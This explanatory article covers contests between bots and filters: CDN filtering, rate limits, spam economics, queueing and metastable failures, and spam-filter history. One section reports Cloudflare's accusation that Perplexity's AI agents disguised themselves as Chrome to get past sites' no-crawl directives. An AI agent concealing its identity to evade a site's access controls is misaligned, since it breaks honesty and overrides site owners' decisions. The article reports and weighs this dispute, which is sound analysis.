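# Arms races between automated attackers and filters, and the fragility of shared internet infrastructure

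## What are these contests between bots and filters, and what do they put at risk?

A bot is a program that uses an online service without a person directing each request. Bots index the web for search engines, send spam, check prices, copy articles and knock websites offline. Most services therefore run filters, automated systems that decide which messages, requests or visitors get through. Since the 1990s, the people who run unwelcome bots have kept changing them to get past the filters, and mail providers, website owners and security companies have kept changing the filters in response.

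The contest takes place on shared infrastructure: servers, networks, software and human review that many parties depend on but few pay for or control. Much of the damage is thus an externality, meaning harm that an activity does to people who take no part in it.

### The path of one request

PatronView is a database of American museum donors with about 1.5 million profile pages. Its sole owner described a year of fighting bots in PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026). Suppose a scraper, a bot that copies content from sites, often against their owners' wishes, requests one of PatronView's profile pages.

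A computer needs a site's numerical address, called an IP address, before it can contact the site. It gets this address from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, where a name server looks up the site's name. If a flood of queries overwhelms the name server, nobody can reach the site, even though the site's own machines are running normally.

The address that comes back belongs to Cloudflare, which PatronView uses as its content delivery network (CDN). A CDN is a company's worldwide set of servers that protect other people's sites and cache their pages, meaning they keep copies close to readers. According to Cloudflare (2025), its machines open the encrypted connection, pass the request through a core program that applies the filters, and then look for a stored copy or fetch the page from the site itself. Cloudflare's *Phases list* puts flood protection first among the filters,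 followed by the site owner's own rules, rate limits, ready-made attack rules and bot rules.

Flood protection defends against distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that real users cannot reach it. These attacks can exhaust the capacity of the network links and of the CDN's own machines.

A rate limit caps how many requests one address may make in a given time, and it can both miss bots and block legitimate users. On 22 April 2026 PatronView received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 addresses, or about ten per address over the whole day. A curious person might make more than that in a few minutes, so almost any limit loose enough for people would have let the bots in. An unwanted bot or message that a filter lets through is a false negative, and a legitimate user it blocks is a false positive. Rate limits produce false positives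 too, because internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, found that Cloudflare's customers rate limit these crowded addresses three times as often as others. Yet on average only 7% of requests from the crowded addresses looked automated, against 13.1% elsewhere. Address sharing is most common where addresses are scarcest, in much of Africa and in parts of Asia, so most false positives probably fall on people there.

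A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter that checks web requests against rules describing known attacks. According to Cloudflare's *Concepts*, the firewall tries its rules in order and stops when a request matches a blocking rule. Such rules match text regardless of the writer's intent. This apparently caused a problem for the programmer Simon Willison in December 2025, when the newsletter service Substack repeatedly failed to save a draft and reported only a "Network error". The draft quoted the full code of a database attack to explain it. Willison (2025) deleted the example and was then able to send the newsletter, two days late. Willison never saw the rule responsible, so this explanation is a good but unconfirmed inference.

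The bot detector then gives the request a score. Cloudflare's *Bot management* describes a scale from 1 to 99, on which 1 means certainly automated and scores under 30 usually mean a bot. Fixed rules compare the request with known fingerprints and give it a 1 if the match is confident, or a 29 if the match is still being assessed. A machine-learning model trained on traffic across the whole network produces most of the other scores. A small script can also test whether the visitor has a real browser. The site's owner decides whether a given score means the request is let in, blocked, slowed down or challenged. A challenge may be a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, or a proof of work, a puzzle that makes the visitor's computer do some computation before the server answers.

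The detector itself can also break. On 18 November 2025, duplicate rows accidentally doubled the size of a file listing the traits that Cloudflare's bot-detection model uses, pushing it past a built-in limit. Servers with the newer software returned error pages, while those with the older software stayed up but scored every request as zero, so sites with a rule against bots blocked people too. The outage is an example of fragility, the tendency of a system to lose much of its service after a small extra load, error or attack.

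If the request passes all this and the CDN holds no copy of the page, it reaches the origin server, the machine that holds the site's content. This is PatronView's weak point. A cache works well when many visitors want the same few pages, but a scraper working through 1.5 million profiles mostly requests pages that nobody else has requested lately. In one week of summer 2026, the server delivered 1.28 million full pages, while the owner's visitor statistics recorded 5,977 page views. When an origin server runs out of capacity, neither people nor bots can get the pages that depend on it.

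### Why the contest does not settle

Bots and filters co-evolve, meaning that a change by one side alters which changes would benefit the other. A spammer who sends everything from one address has no reason to switch while nobody keeps lists of spammers' addresses. Once mail servers start checking such a list, switching addresses becomes the easiest response.

In June 1998, one of the first such blocklists, run by the internet engineer Paul Vixie, cut off Microsoft's mail servers because spammers were relaying messages through them. In *RBL Update*, Vixie (1998) reported that the block lasted three and a half days and that Microsoft first responded by moving the mail relays to different addresses. A large, legitimate company had reacted to the block as a spammer would. The dispute delayed mail for Microsoft's customers, who had no say in it.

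Later rounds followed the same logic with domain names. Spammers learned to register a new domain and send from it at once, before it could acquire a bad reputation. Blocklist makers responded with lists of newly registered domains. An article published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, explains that the owner of a legitimate new domain has little reason to send mail from it in the first 24 hours. These lists presumably give spammers a reason to buy domains early and let them age.

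The owner of the website PatronView began by blocking crawlers that identified themselves. In April the site was flooded with requests that didn't, nearly all from Chinese addresses, and the owner blocked all of China. Within days another wave, which the owner took to be a copycat, arrived from Vietnam, and the owner blocked Vietnam and Singapore too. Because 95.9% of the site's search visitors are American, the blocks do it little harm, but they shut out every reader in three countries.

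Escalation has limits, because a scraper's operator gives up when a page is worth less than the effort of getting it. The evidence from PatronView on how soon that happens is mixed. The site's owner called the number of April bots that passed Cloudflare's invisible challenge alarming, but only 0.24% of the site's CAPTCHAs get solved, and most bots do not try.

### Three kinds of sender

Criminals send spam, test stolen passwords and launch DDoS attacks, often from a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. The devices may be ordinary doorbells or heating controls whose owners don't know they have been hijacked. The threat of attack can also lead engineers to misread other problems. During the November 2025 failure, Cloudflare's staff at first suspected Aisuru, a botnet then responsible for a series of very large DDoS attacks, and lost time as a result.

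A different group collects pages that anyone may read, which is often lawful, though many sites don't want it. It mainly uses crawlers, bots that follow links and fetch many pages for a search index or AI training data. *AI Pulse Circadian Rhythms Reveal AI Bot Behavior*, from Akamai, another large CDN company, lists OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot among the training crawlers. Both identify themselves, but other collectors hide, some of them behind a residential proxy, a service that sends a customer's traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like ordinary users' traffic. Akamai's *AI Pulse How AI Bots Surface Your Content* reports that scrapers evading identification produce nearly three times as much traffic as the AI bots. The digital-rights group EFF points out that search engines, the Internet Archive and much scientific research depend on scraping, and holds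 that "scraping itself is not the problem", only scraping that damages sites. PatronView's owner also built the database by scraping public documents, though only a few times a year.

The newest group is software that acts for a particular user. An AI search agent fetches web pages on demand to answer a user's question; other agents fill shopping baskets or book tables. There is decent evidence that people prompt these fetches. Cloudflare plotted July 2025 requests from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for OpenAI's chatbot, and the volume rose and fell once a day, as human activity does. A crawler building an index would not need to follow a daily cycle.

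Filters have trouble telling these groups apart because they rely on a visitor's address, the timing of its requests and its user-agent string, the name that software gives for itself, which can be false. None of these shows the visitor's motive. The security company Thales found that more than 10% of sessions by AI fetchers and nearly 9% of sessions by AI crawlers triggered rules written for malicious bots, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. Some of those sessions may well have been malicious, but the overlap is large enough that a site that blocks everything that looks malicious will also turn away some people's AI assistants.

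### Attack, or reading on someone's behalf?

Site operators tend to describe bots' activity as floods, attacks and theft, while AI developers tend to describe it as reading public pages or serving a user. The oldest attempt at an agreement between sites and bots is robots.txt, a file in which site operators list what bots may fetch. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed Koster's own website, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Compliance is voluntary. The IETF's formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

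The two positions clashed in August 2025. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its bots as an ordinary Chrome browser when sites blocked them. They said a well-behaved bot identifies itself truthfully, keeps a separate identity for each purpose, stays within rate limits and complies when a site refuses it access. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic, and that in any case its agents are not crawlers. It said they fetch a page to answer a question a person has just asked, and neither store the page nor train on it. Perplexity argued that blocking these agents blocks the person using them, and would create a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether an infrastructure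 company approves of a user's tools.

Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Cloudflare sells filters and Perplexity sells an agent. Perplexity's distinction is still real, and it matters for deciding whom a block hurts. But the origin server has to build the same page whoever wanted it, and acting for a user doesn't explain why an agent should conceal what it is. The practical reason is that an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Honesty therefore conflicts with access, and no technical standard will remove that conflict of interest.

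An American appeals court has since taken up part of the question in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. The dispute centered on Perplexity's refusal to label the assistant's visits. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that under the federal anti-hacking law the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which along with the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, welcomed the outcome in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

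The ruling is narrow. It lifted a preliminary injunction and left Amazon free to restrict its users through its terms of service. It rested on the fact that Comet runs on the user's own machine, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court did not decide the different case of an AI search agent that fetches pages from its company's data centre.

Some defenders of an open web worry less about either company than about the new barriers. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) warned that these may break everything else, and they are already hurting the non-profit Internet Archive. By mid-2026, Techdirt reported, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Archive's access to their stories because publishers fear that AI companies will scrape its copies.

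### What both sides draw on

Mail servers and network links were the first shared resources to suffer. Vixie at first discarded all traffic from networks known for spam, including web visits. *History Question* (Vixie, 2008) credits a colleague, Eric Ziegast, with the idea of publishing the list of these networks through DNS, so that mail servers could look up each sender and refuse only the mail. This moved some of the work onto name servers. More than ten years later, machines around the world were still sending queries to the list's original address, though the queries no longer served a purpose.

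Small and volunteer-run sites have the least spare capacity. EFF warns that heavy scraping may eventually lead some sites, not just these, to shut down rather than handle the traffic. Many sites use protection companies instead, which concentrates the risk. Cloudflare alone serves 7.6 billion challenges a day, and at that scale outsiders have trouble getting an error corrected. In *Captchas on Cloudflare-Proxied Sites*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, a cloud provider described users who had faced CAPTCHAs for about a month. Cloudflare's support staff referred the provider to the websites, and the websites referred it back to Cloudflare.

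These contests also take up maintainers' time, which people seldom count. Amazon can assign employees to build tools against a single browser. PatronView's owner spent a year fighting bots, and one person who replied to the owner's tweet about the flood of Chinese traffic had given up because the countermeasures made life too complicated.

### Timeline

- **October 1997:** Ziegast publishes the first email blocklist that works through DNS.
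- **June 1998:** Vixie's blocklist cuts off Microsoft's mail servers for three and a half days.
- **May 1999:** A public list of mail relays open to spammers appears, as Spam Resource's *MAPS ancient history* (2008) recalls.
- **September 2022:** The IETF publishes the robots.txt standard.
- **July 2025:** Cloudflare announces that it will block AI crawlers by default, a date that follows from Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war*.
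- **August 2025:** Cloudflare and Perplexity dispute the status of AI search agents.
- **18 November 2025:** A faulty bot-detection file disrupts Cloudflare's network.
- **22 April 2026:** PatronView receives 3.6 million requests in a day.
- **4 August 2026:** The appeals court rules for Perplexity against Amazon.
- **10 September 2026:** The court leaves that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

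## Why do the contests hurt people who take no part in them?

Sending an email costs a spammer almost nothing, but mail providers pay for the servers and filters that handle it, and readers spend time deleting whatever gets through. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), the best-known attempt to measure these costs, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Rao and Reiley called this ratio of roughly 100 to 1 spam's "externality ratio", the harm to other people for each dollar the activity earns.

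### Where the hundred to one comes from

Most of the $20 billion is the value of readers' time. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign website, rebuilt the calculation from the article's assumptions: spammers send 90 billion messages a day, 1.2% of them reach an inbox, and deleting each one takes five seconds. That adds up to 547.5 million hours a year, worth $13.7 billion at an assumed American wage of $25 an hour. The remaining $6.5 billion pays for anti-spam software, the staff who run it and extra servers. Rao and Reiley, quoted by Hern (2012) in the New Statesman, wrote that spam forces mail providers to run more than five times the server capacity they would otherwise need.

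The revenue figure is based on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spam operations. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) describes a study in which a team altered 345 million pharmaceutical advertisements as a botnet sent them and counted the responses. Blocklists stopped three quarters of the messages. The other 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every three million messages.

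Such a response rate can be profitable only because sending is so cheap. Rao and Reiley put the going price at $20 to $50 per million emails, according to dotat.at's *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year*. Even at $50, and with only one message in 83 arriving, each message that reaches an inbox costs the sender less than half a cent. The five seconds the reader spends on it are worth 3.5 cents at the wage the article uses. The spammer doesn't pay for that time, so its cost has no effect on how much spam goes out.

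Other harmful activities appear to do less harm than spam relative to what they bring in. Driving does about five cents of external harm a mile and brings in about 60 cents of benefit. Hern gives Rao and Reiley's figures for car theft as about $10 billion of harm for about $1 billion of revenue to the thieves, or 10 to 1. The comparison with theft is uncertain, because Reiley and Rao (2012), in the working paper that preceded the article, made spam's ratio only three times that of car theft, which implies about 33 to 1 for theft. Spam's ratio is higher in both versions, probably because a stolen car is still worth something to the thief, whereas almost nobody gets any value from a spam message.

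### How well the estimate holds up

The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each spam message takes five seconds to deal with. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), asked around and concluded that it takes more like one second, which would cut the cost of readers' time from $14 billion to $2.8 billion. Stop Junk Mail objected to pricing the time at all. It calculated that an average American internet user loses 22 seconds a day, worth 15 cents, and argued that the user would not have earned the 15 cents otherwise. That is a fair objection to valuing the time at a wage, but the time still has value because people also value their leisure.

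It is also unclear whose time is being counted. Rao and Reiley's abstract refers to American costs, while the passage Hern quotes describes the $20 billion as worldwide. The figure for readers' time is probably too high in either case. The 90 billion messages are a global count, which is far too many for an American total, and a global total would value everyone's time at an American wage.

The estimate of the technology cost is even less certain. Gans called the $6.5 billion a guess and noted that it is about the annual revenue of Symantec, a large security company. Part of such revenue is profit, so it overstates the labour and equipment used. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote only that worldwide spending on spam prevention "probably exceeded a billion dollars".

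Repeating the calculation with these alternatives gives a sense of the range. The last row uses $300 million for spammers' revenue, the figure that Hern and Gans both took from the research.

| Assumptions | Readers' time | Technology | Spammers' revenue | Cost per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Reiley | $13.7bn | $6.5bn | $0.2bn | $101 |
| One second per message | $2.8bn | $6.5bn | $0.2bn | $47 |
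| Readers' time worth nothing | $0 | $6.5bn | $0.2bn | $33 |
| One second, $1bn for prevention | $2.8bn | $1bn | $0.2bn | $19 |
| The same, with higher revenue | $2.8bn | $1bn | $0.3bn | $13 |

So 100 to 1 is near the top of what these inputs support, though even the least favourable row leaves other people paying many times what spammers earn. The calculation also understates the harm in one respect, because it omits legitimate mail that filters throw away, which Rao and Reiley list among the harms of spam. The revenue figure could be off in either direction. It relies on response rates from the team that infiltrated the Storm botnet, which warned other researchers "strongly" against applying them beyond the campaigns it had measured (quoted in Schneier 2008). Rao and Reiley used the rates despite this warning because little else was available.

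Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) dispute the premise that spam does only harm. They treat non-deceptive commercial spam as advertising and argue that people's behaviour shows real demand for it. Some buyers presumably get what they wanted. But 28 purchases from 82 million messages is very little demand, and each buyer would have to benefit enormously to reduce the net harm much.

Anderson and colleagues found a similar imbalance using different figures. The botnet that sent a third of the spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while prevention cost a billion dollars or more. But this compares one botnet's income with the cost of stopping all spam. If the rest of the spam earned money at the same rate, the ratio of prevention spending to botnet owners' income would fall from about 370 to 1 to about 120 to 1. That is still higher than Rao and Reiley's ratio, partly because it excludes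 the merchants' earnings.

For cybercrime in general, the imbalance between losses and defence costs is less extreme than people sometimes suggest. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by most of the same group, found that new computer crimes cost a typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defence costs tens of dollars. Clayton (2020), who worked on both studies, gave the figures on a slide as 10 cents and about $100. But the same defences also protect against payment fraud, which itself costs people tens of dollars a year, so dividing one number by the other exaggerates the waste. The 2012 study's summary is more useful here. It put criminals' earnings at perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen, and indirect and defence costs at least ten times as high. The study did not add up its table, on the grounds that it would be "entirely misleading to provide totals" when many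 entries were rough guesses.

Both research groups concluded that defenders should rely less on filters and more on going after the criminals' business. Anderson and colleagues wanted more police work, while Rao and Reiley favoured pressure on the few banks that process spammers' payments.

### Why defenders spend so much

A standard economic model of a contest helps to explain the imbalance. A defender and an attacker each spend money on the fight, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The defender has V1 at stake and the attacker V2. If they spend x1 and x2, the defender's expected gain is V1·x1/(x1 + x2) − x1, and the attacker's has the same form. Each side raises its spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra chance:

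V1·x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1 and V2·x1/(x1 + x2)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other shows that the sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting that back gives the defender's spending:

x1 = V1²V2/(V1 + V2)²

If the defender has 100 at stake and the attacker has 1, the defender spends about 0.98, the attacker spends about 0.01, and the defender wins 100 times out of 101. Because the attacker wins so rarely, it collects only about 0.01 on average. The defender therefore spends about 99 times what the attacker collects, without making any mistake. A lopsided ratio like the one for spam can arise simply because one side has much more to lose.

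In the model, however, a lone defender always spends less than the attacker's prize, here 0.98 against 1. If a single defender had paid Rao and Reiley's $6.5 billion for anti-spam technology while spammers collected $200 million, the formula implies that spammers would have earned about $6.9 billion a year against no resistance. Nobody has measured that prize, but the figure seems too high. The number of people willing to buy pills from a stranger is limited, and Rao and Reiley themselves thought that email would hardly remain popular without filters.

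When many defenders each pay separately, their total spending can exceed the ceiling. The same spam campaign or scraping program works against thousands of targets, and every target has to deal with all of it. Suppose one attack threatens 100 sites that each have 100 at stake, and the attacker could gain a total of 1 from all of them. Each site still spends 0.98, so together they spend 98, while a single shared defence would cost them about 1. This is much of the reason blocklists and CDNs exist, and why sites rely on so few of them.

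Defenders ignore the burden on users unless users leave. According to Conversable Economist, mail providers made CAPTCHAs harder as spammers' software improved, until many real people struggled with them. Spammers instead hired people to solve the puzzles, at advertised wages that fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 per thousand in 2009. At the 2009 rate, a spammer paid a tenth of a cent per puzzle. A legitimate user who spent five seconds on one lost time worth 3.5 cents at the wage Rao and Reiley use, 35 times as much, and neither the spammer nor the mail provider compensated the user.

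Rao and Reiley estimated that without investment in filters people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion, though they warned against taking the number literally. Gans replied that people would give up on email long before that, and that the $8 billion to $20 billion is best understood as the price of a mail system in which strangers can write to each other. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Gans also pointed out that the security companies have little reason to want the arms race to end.

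### One party's weak protection

In the contest model, a defender's safety depends on its own spending and the attacker's, but on a network it also depends on how well its neighbours protect themselves. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied firms whose risk depends partly on whether other firms invest in protection, starting with airlines, where a bag that one carrier fails to screen can end up on another carrier's plane. For a wide range of costs and risks, they found two stable outcomes: either every firm invests in protection or none does.

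When a firm skips protection, it exposes its neighbours to attack and gives them less reason to protect themselves. In a simple example, a firm would lose $1,000 from a break-in and has a 10% chance of suffering a direct one, which it can eliminate by spending $70. Its network also connects to a neighbour's, and if the neighbour is unprotected, there is a 50% chance that an attacker gets in that way. If the neighbour is protected, the $70 prevents an expected loss of $100 and is worth spending. If the neighbour is unprotected, the $70 prevents an expected loss of only $50, because half the time an attacker would have got in through the neighbour anyway, so the firm sensibly doesn't spend it. With two unprotected neighbours, the prevented loss falls to $25.

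Botnets weaken the incentive further, since the owner of a hijacked device often suffers little from the attacks it carries out on others. Anderson and colleagues estimated that about 6% of Britain's 19 million broadband subscribers had a machine in a botnet at some point in 2010. Criminals could pay a specialist $130 to infect a thousand American computers, or 13 cents each, while an owner might spend hundreds of dollars to clean or replace one.

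Internet providers are well placed to spot infected customers, but acting on what they find mostly benefits strangers. Finnish providers acted on most of the infected machines they detected, while British providers acted on only a small fraction. A German call centre notified 315,518 people in its first year for about €2 million, or a little over €6 a person. That is cheap compared with the clean-up costs, so a lack of incentive probably explains the low British effort more than the expense does.

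### How load turns into delay

The harm so far is mostly lost money and time. Bots can also make a service slow or unavailable for all its users, and this happens much more abruptly than one might expect.

Consider a server that can handle 100 requests a second, with requests arriving at random and taking varying amounts of work. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a request spends waiting and being processed is

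1/(capacity − load)

At 40 requests a second, the average wait is 17 milliseconds, which nobody notices. It rises to 200 milliseconds at 95 requests a second and to one second at 99, so the last four add more than four times as much delay as the 55 before them. At 100 or more, the queue grows without limit. For comparison, the flood that hit PatronView on 22 April 2026 averaged 42 requests a second over the day.

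The delay occurs because requests that arrive at random sometimes come in clumps. A server with plenty of spare capacity clears a clump quickly, but a nearly full one is still working through it when the next arrives. Real websites have several machines and stored copies of popular pages, so their exact figures differ, but waiting times climb in the same way as spare capacity runs out.

The same formula gives the delay that each extra request causes other users. One more request per second raises everyone's wait slightly, and those increases add up to load/(capacity − load)² seconds for each extra request. At a load of 40, an extra request delays other users by a total of about 11 milliseconds. At 95 the total is 3.8 seconds, though the request itself waits only a fifth of a second, and at 99 it is 99 seconds. A scraper's operator who sees pages arriving in 200 milliseconds may honestly think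 the site is handling the load, and cannot see the delay the scraper causes everyone else.

### When the overload outlasts its cause

A service sometimes fails to recover after the extra traffic stops. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, named this a "metastable failure", a breakdown that keeps itself going after its trigger has disappeared. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, describes the pattern as a shock, such as a spike in load or the loss of some machines, after which the system continues to handle less work than before.

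Retries are the easiest cause to follow. Under an ordinary load of 60 requests a second, the same server answers in 25 milliseconds on average. If a scraper adds another 100 requests a second for a few minutes, the queue grows by 60 requests every second, and within two seconds new arrivals wait more than a second. If visitors' software gives up after one second and tries again, up to twice, the abandoned requests stay in the queue, and the server spends its time building pages that nobody is waiting for.

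After the scraper leaves, the ordinary visitors are still sending up to three requests each, or 180 a second, to a server that can handle 100. The queue stays long, so requests keep timing out and causing more retries. The site could safely handle 60 visitors a second in the morning, but the same number is now enough to keep it down. To recover, the operator has to turn off the retries and clear the queue, or turn away nearly half of the visitors so that the rest, at three requests each, fit within the server's capacity.

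Nothing in the example is broken, and retrying an occasional lost request usually makes a service more reliable. Bronson and colleagues write in their abstract, reprinted by Tanglao (2022), that such failures can occur without any hardware fault, configuration error or software bug, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. The resulting outages at large internet companies lasted from minutes to hours.

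Their examples came from Facebook, but Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched published incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* and found cases at many organisations, including small ones. Published reports are a selective sample, so they show that the failures are widespread but not how common they are. Brooker (2021), an engineer, welcomed the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such problems.

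Metastable failures are harder to predict than to explain afterwards. In 2021 Bronson and colleagues described building systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen yet as an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combined queueing models with simulations to work out when a simple example service would be vulnerable. A website's owner has much less information to work with, because they can't see how thousands of different bots and browsers will respond to a timeout.

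### Four routes from contest to fragility

The contest between bots and filters can make shared infrastructure fragile through load, wrongful blocking, dependence on a few protectors, and hurried changes to filters.

Load uses up spare capacity, so a surge the site would once have absorbed now slows the site down or sets off a metastable failure. More servers help, but the site's owner has to pay for them.

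Filters can wrongly cut people off from a service even when every machine is working normally. When an operator under pressure tightens a filter, it blocks some legitimate users along with the bots. Operators notice this less readily than overload, because a blocked user leaves little trace except perhaps a complaint.

People and sites come to depend on a few companies for protection because a shared defence costs less than separate ones. Anderson and colleagues expected Google and Microsoft to gain as spam drove people to mail services with good filters. A small site that shares a defence gets better protection than it could afford alone, but a mistake by the company providing it can affect all of that company's customers at once.

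Because attackers adapt within days or hours, a filter's operator has a strong reason to send each update everywhere at once and little time to test it. A faulty file can then spread as fast as a good one, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025. When this happens at a company that protects many sites, users of many unrelated sites lose access, and their browsers and apps may start retrying.

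## What did thirty years of spam filtering do to email?

In the early 1990s, almost any mail server would accept a message from any other, and many would forward mail for anyone. Spammers exploited both practices, and mail providers spent the next three decades restricting them. Email still works, and most people see little of the spam sent to them, but someone who sets up a new server can no longer expect others to accept its mail.

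### From blocklists to botnets

Once enough mail servers checked the blocklists of the late 1990s, spammers needed a steady supply of IP addresses with no bad record, which they could get by taking over other people's home computers. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) says large botnets arose for this reason.

The same researchers measured how quickly machines in Storm, a large botnet of the time, appeared on a blocklist that held four to six million IP addresses on any given day. Of the 40,864 Storm machines that sent back delivery reports, 81% appeared on the list. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam, and half of the other listed machines were added within an hour and a half of receiving instructions.

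A hijacked computer was therefore useful to a spammer for only a short time against mail servers that checked the list. Many servers didn't check it, and Storm's owners could replace the machines they lost. The researchers estimated that the botnet's recruiting emails, disguised as greeting cards, could bring in between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

### Filtering by words

A blocklist takes no account of what a message says. Around 2000, researchers began testing filters that did, using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The filter's raw material is a count of how often each word appears in known spam and in legitimate mail. For each word in a new message, the filter updates the odds that the message is spam:

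new odds = old odds × (share of spam with the word ÷ share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The word "pharmacy" appears in 20% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 40. A message that contains it has odds of 40 to 1, or a 97.6% chance of being spam. If the message also contains "meeting", which appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, the odds drop to 4 to 1, or 80%. If "Thursday" has the same frequencies as "meeting", adding it brings the chance down to 29%, and the filter delivers the message. (The multiplication assumes that words occur independently of each other. They don't, but the method works surprisingly well anyway.)

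To beat this arithmetic, spammers padded their advertisements with innocent words and misspelled the incriminating ones. Some put the advertisement into a picture, which left the filter no words to count. Storm automated the rewording by having its machines fill in templates from lists of subject lines and other phrases, so every message was different. Kanich and colleagues add that content filters pushed spammers to send more, since a smaller share got through.

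Padding also hurts people who have never sent spam. Once spammers use "meeting" and "Thursday" as often as everyone else does, those words no longer help a filter tell spam from legitimate mail. A real pharmacist's email proposing a meeting on Thursday used to get a spam score of 29%. It now scores 97.6% and goes to the junk folder, even though the filter's word counts are accurate. Modern filters weigh a lot of evidence besides words, which reduces this kind of error but doesn't eliminate it.

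Spammers now use QR codes to hide text from filters, as they once did with picture spam. According to *Spam and phishing in 2025*, a yearly review by the Russian security company Kaspersky, blackmailers used to disguise their cryptocurrency wallet addresses with stray characters so that filters would miss them, but in 2025 they switched to QR codes. Other criminals moved their QR codes from the message into an attached PDF, so a filter has to open the attachment to find them.

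### Proving who sent a message

Email's original design let a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make forgery harder:

- With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that receivers can check against a key the domain publishes.
- With DMARC, the owner tells receivers what to do when the visible "From" address doesn't match a domain that passed either check.

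These standards establish which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether anyone wants it. A spammer can register a domain and correctly authenticate the mail sent from it. A hijacked account at a real company is even more useful to a spammer, because its mail comes from the company's own server with a valid signature and passes all three checks. Kaspersky describes one way to get such accounts, using fake German tax forms that collected people's email passwords.

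Some spammers can now send scams through a legitimate company's servers without stealing an account. They create a survey in Google Forms, write the scam into its description and enter the victim's email address as the respondent's. Google then sends the victim a genuine notification containing the scam. Others have registered an organisation with OpenAI, entered a fraudulent link as its name and invited their victims to join.

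Mail providers can do little about this at the server level, because refusing mail from Google would cut off everyone who uses Gmail. Vixie could block Microsoft's servers in 1998, but it is hard to imagine anyone blocking Google's today. A small company with one server, however, will probably be on a blocklist within hours if a hijacked account sends a burst of spam.

### What Storm's owners earned

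The estimate that spam does a hundred dollars of harm for each dollar it earns relies on response rates that Kanich and colleagues measured by joining the Storm botnet. Storm's ordinary machines fetched their orders from the owners' servers through go-between machines. The researchers ran eight go-betweens and rewrote the orders so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. They counted each visitor who reached a copy's purchase page as a sale.

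| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, spring 2008 | Count |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers thought they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, which implies revenue of roughly $7,000 a day for the whole campaign. With only 28 sales, that figure could be off by a third or more in either direction by chance alone.

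The going rate for sending spam was just under $80 per million messages, so hiring someone to send this spam would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the sales it brought in. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably advertising on their own behalf, and that their profit margins might be thin enough for a new defence to hurt them.

The researchers also added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none got through at Hotmail. A commercial filtering appliance at their own university, on slightly lenient settings, let through one in 760. The researchers warned against ranking the services on a single campaign. Even so, the gap between the big free webmail services and an institution filtering its own mail is large, and it gave people a good reason to switch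 to the big services.

### Cutting off McColo

Filters deal with spam after somebody has sent it, but in November 2008 defenders could observe the effect of stopping it at the source. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers of six major botnets. After a Washington Post investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November, and the botnets' owners lost contact with them.

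Estimates of the drop in spam ran from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, counted about 60% fewer delivery attempts. It thought the low estimates probably came from places that measured spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another network, its botnets started sending again, because the hijacked machines had lacked only instructions.

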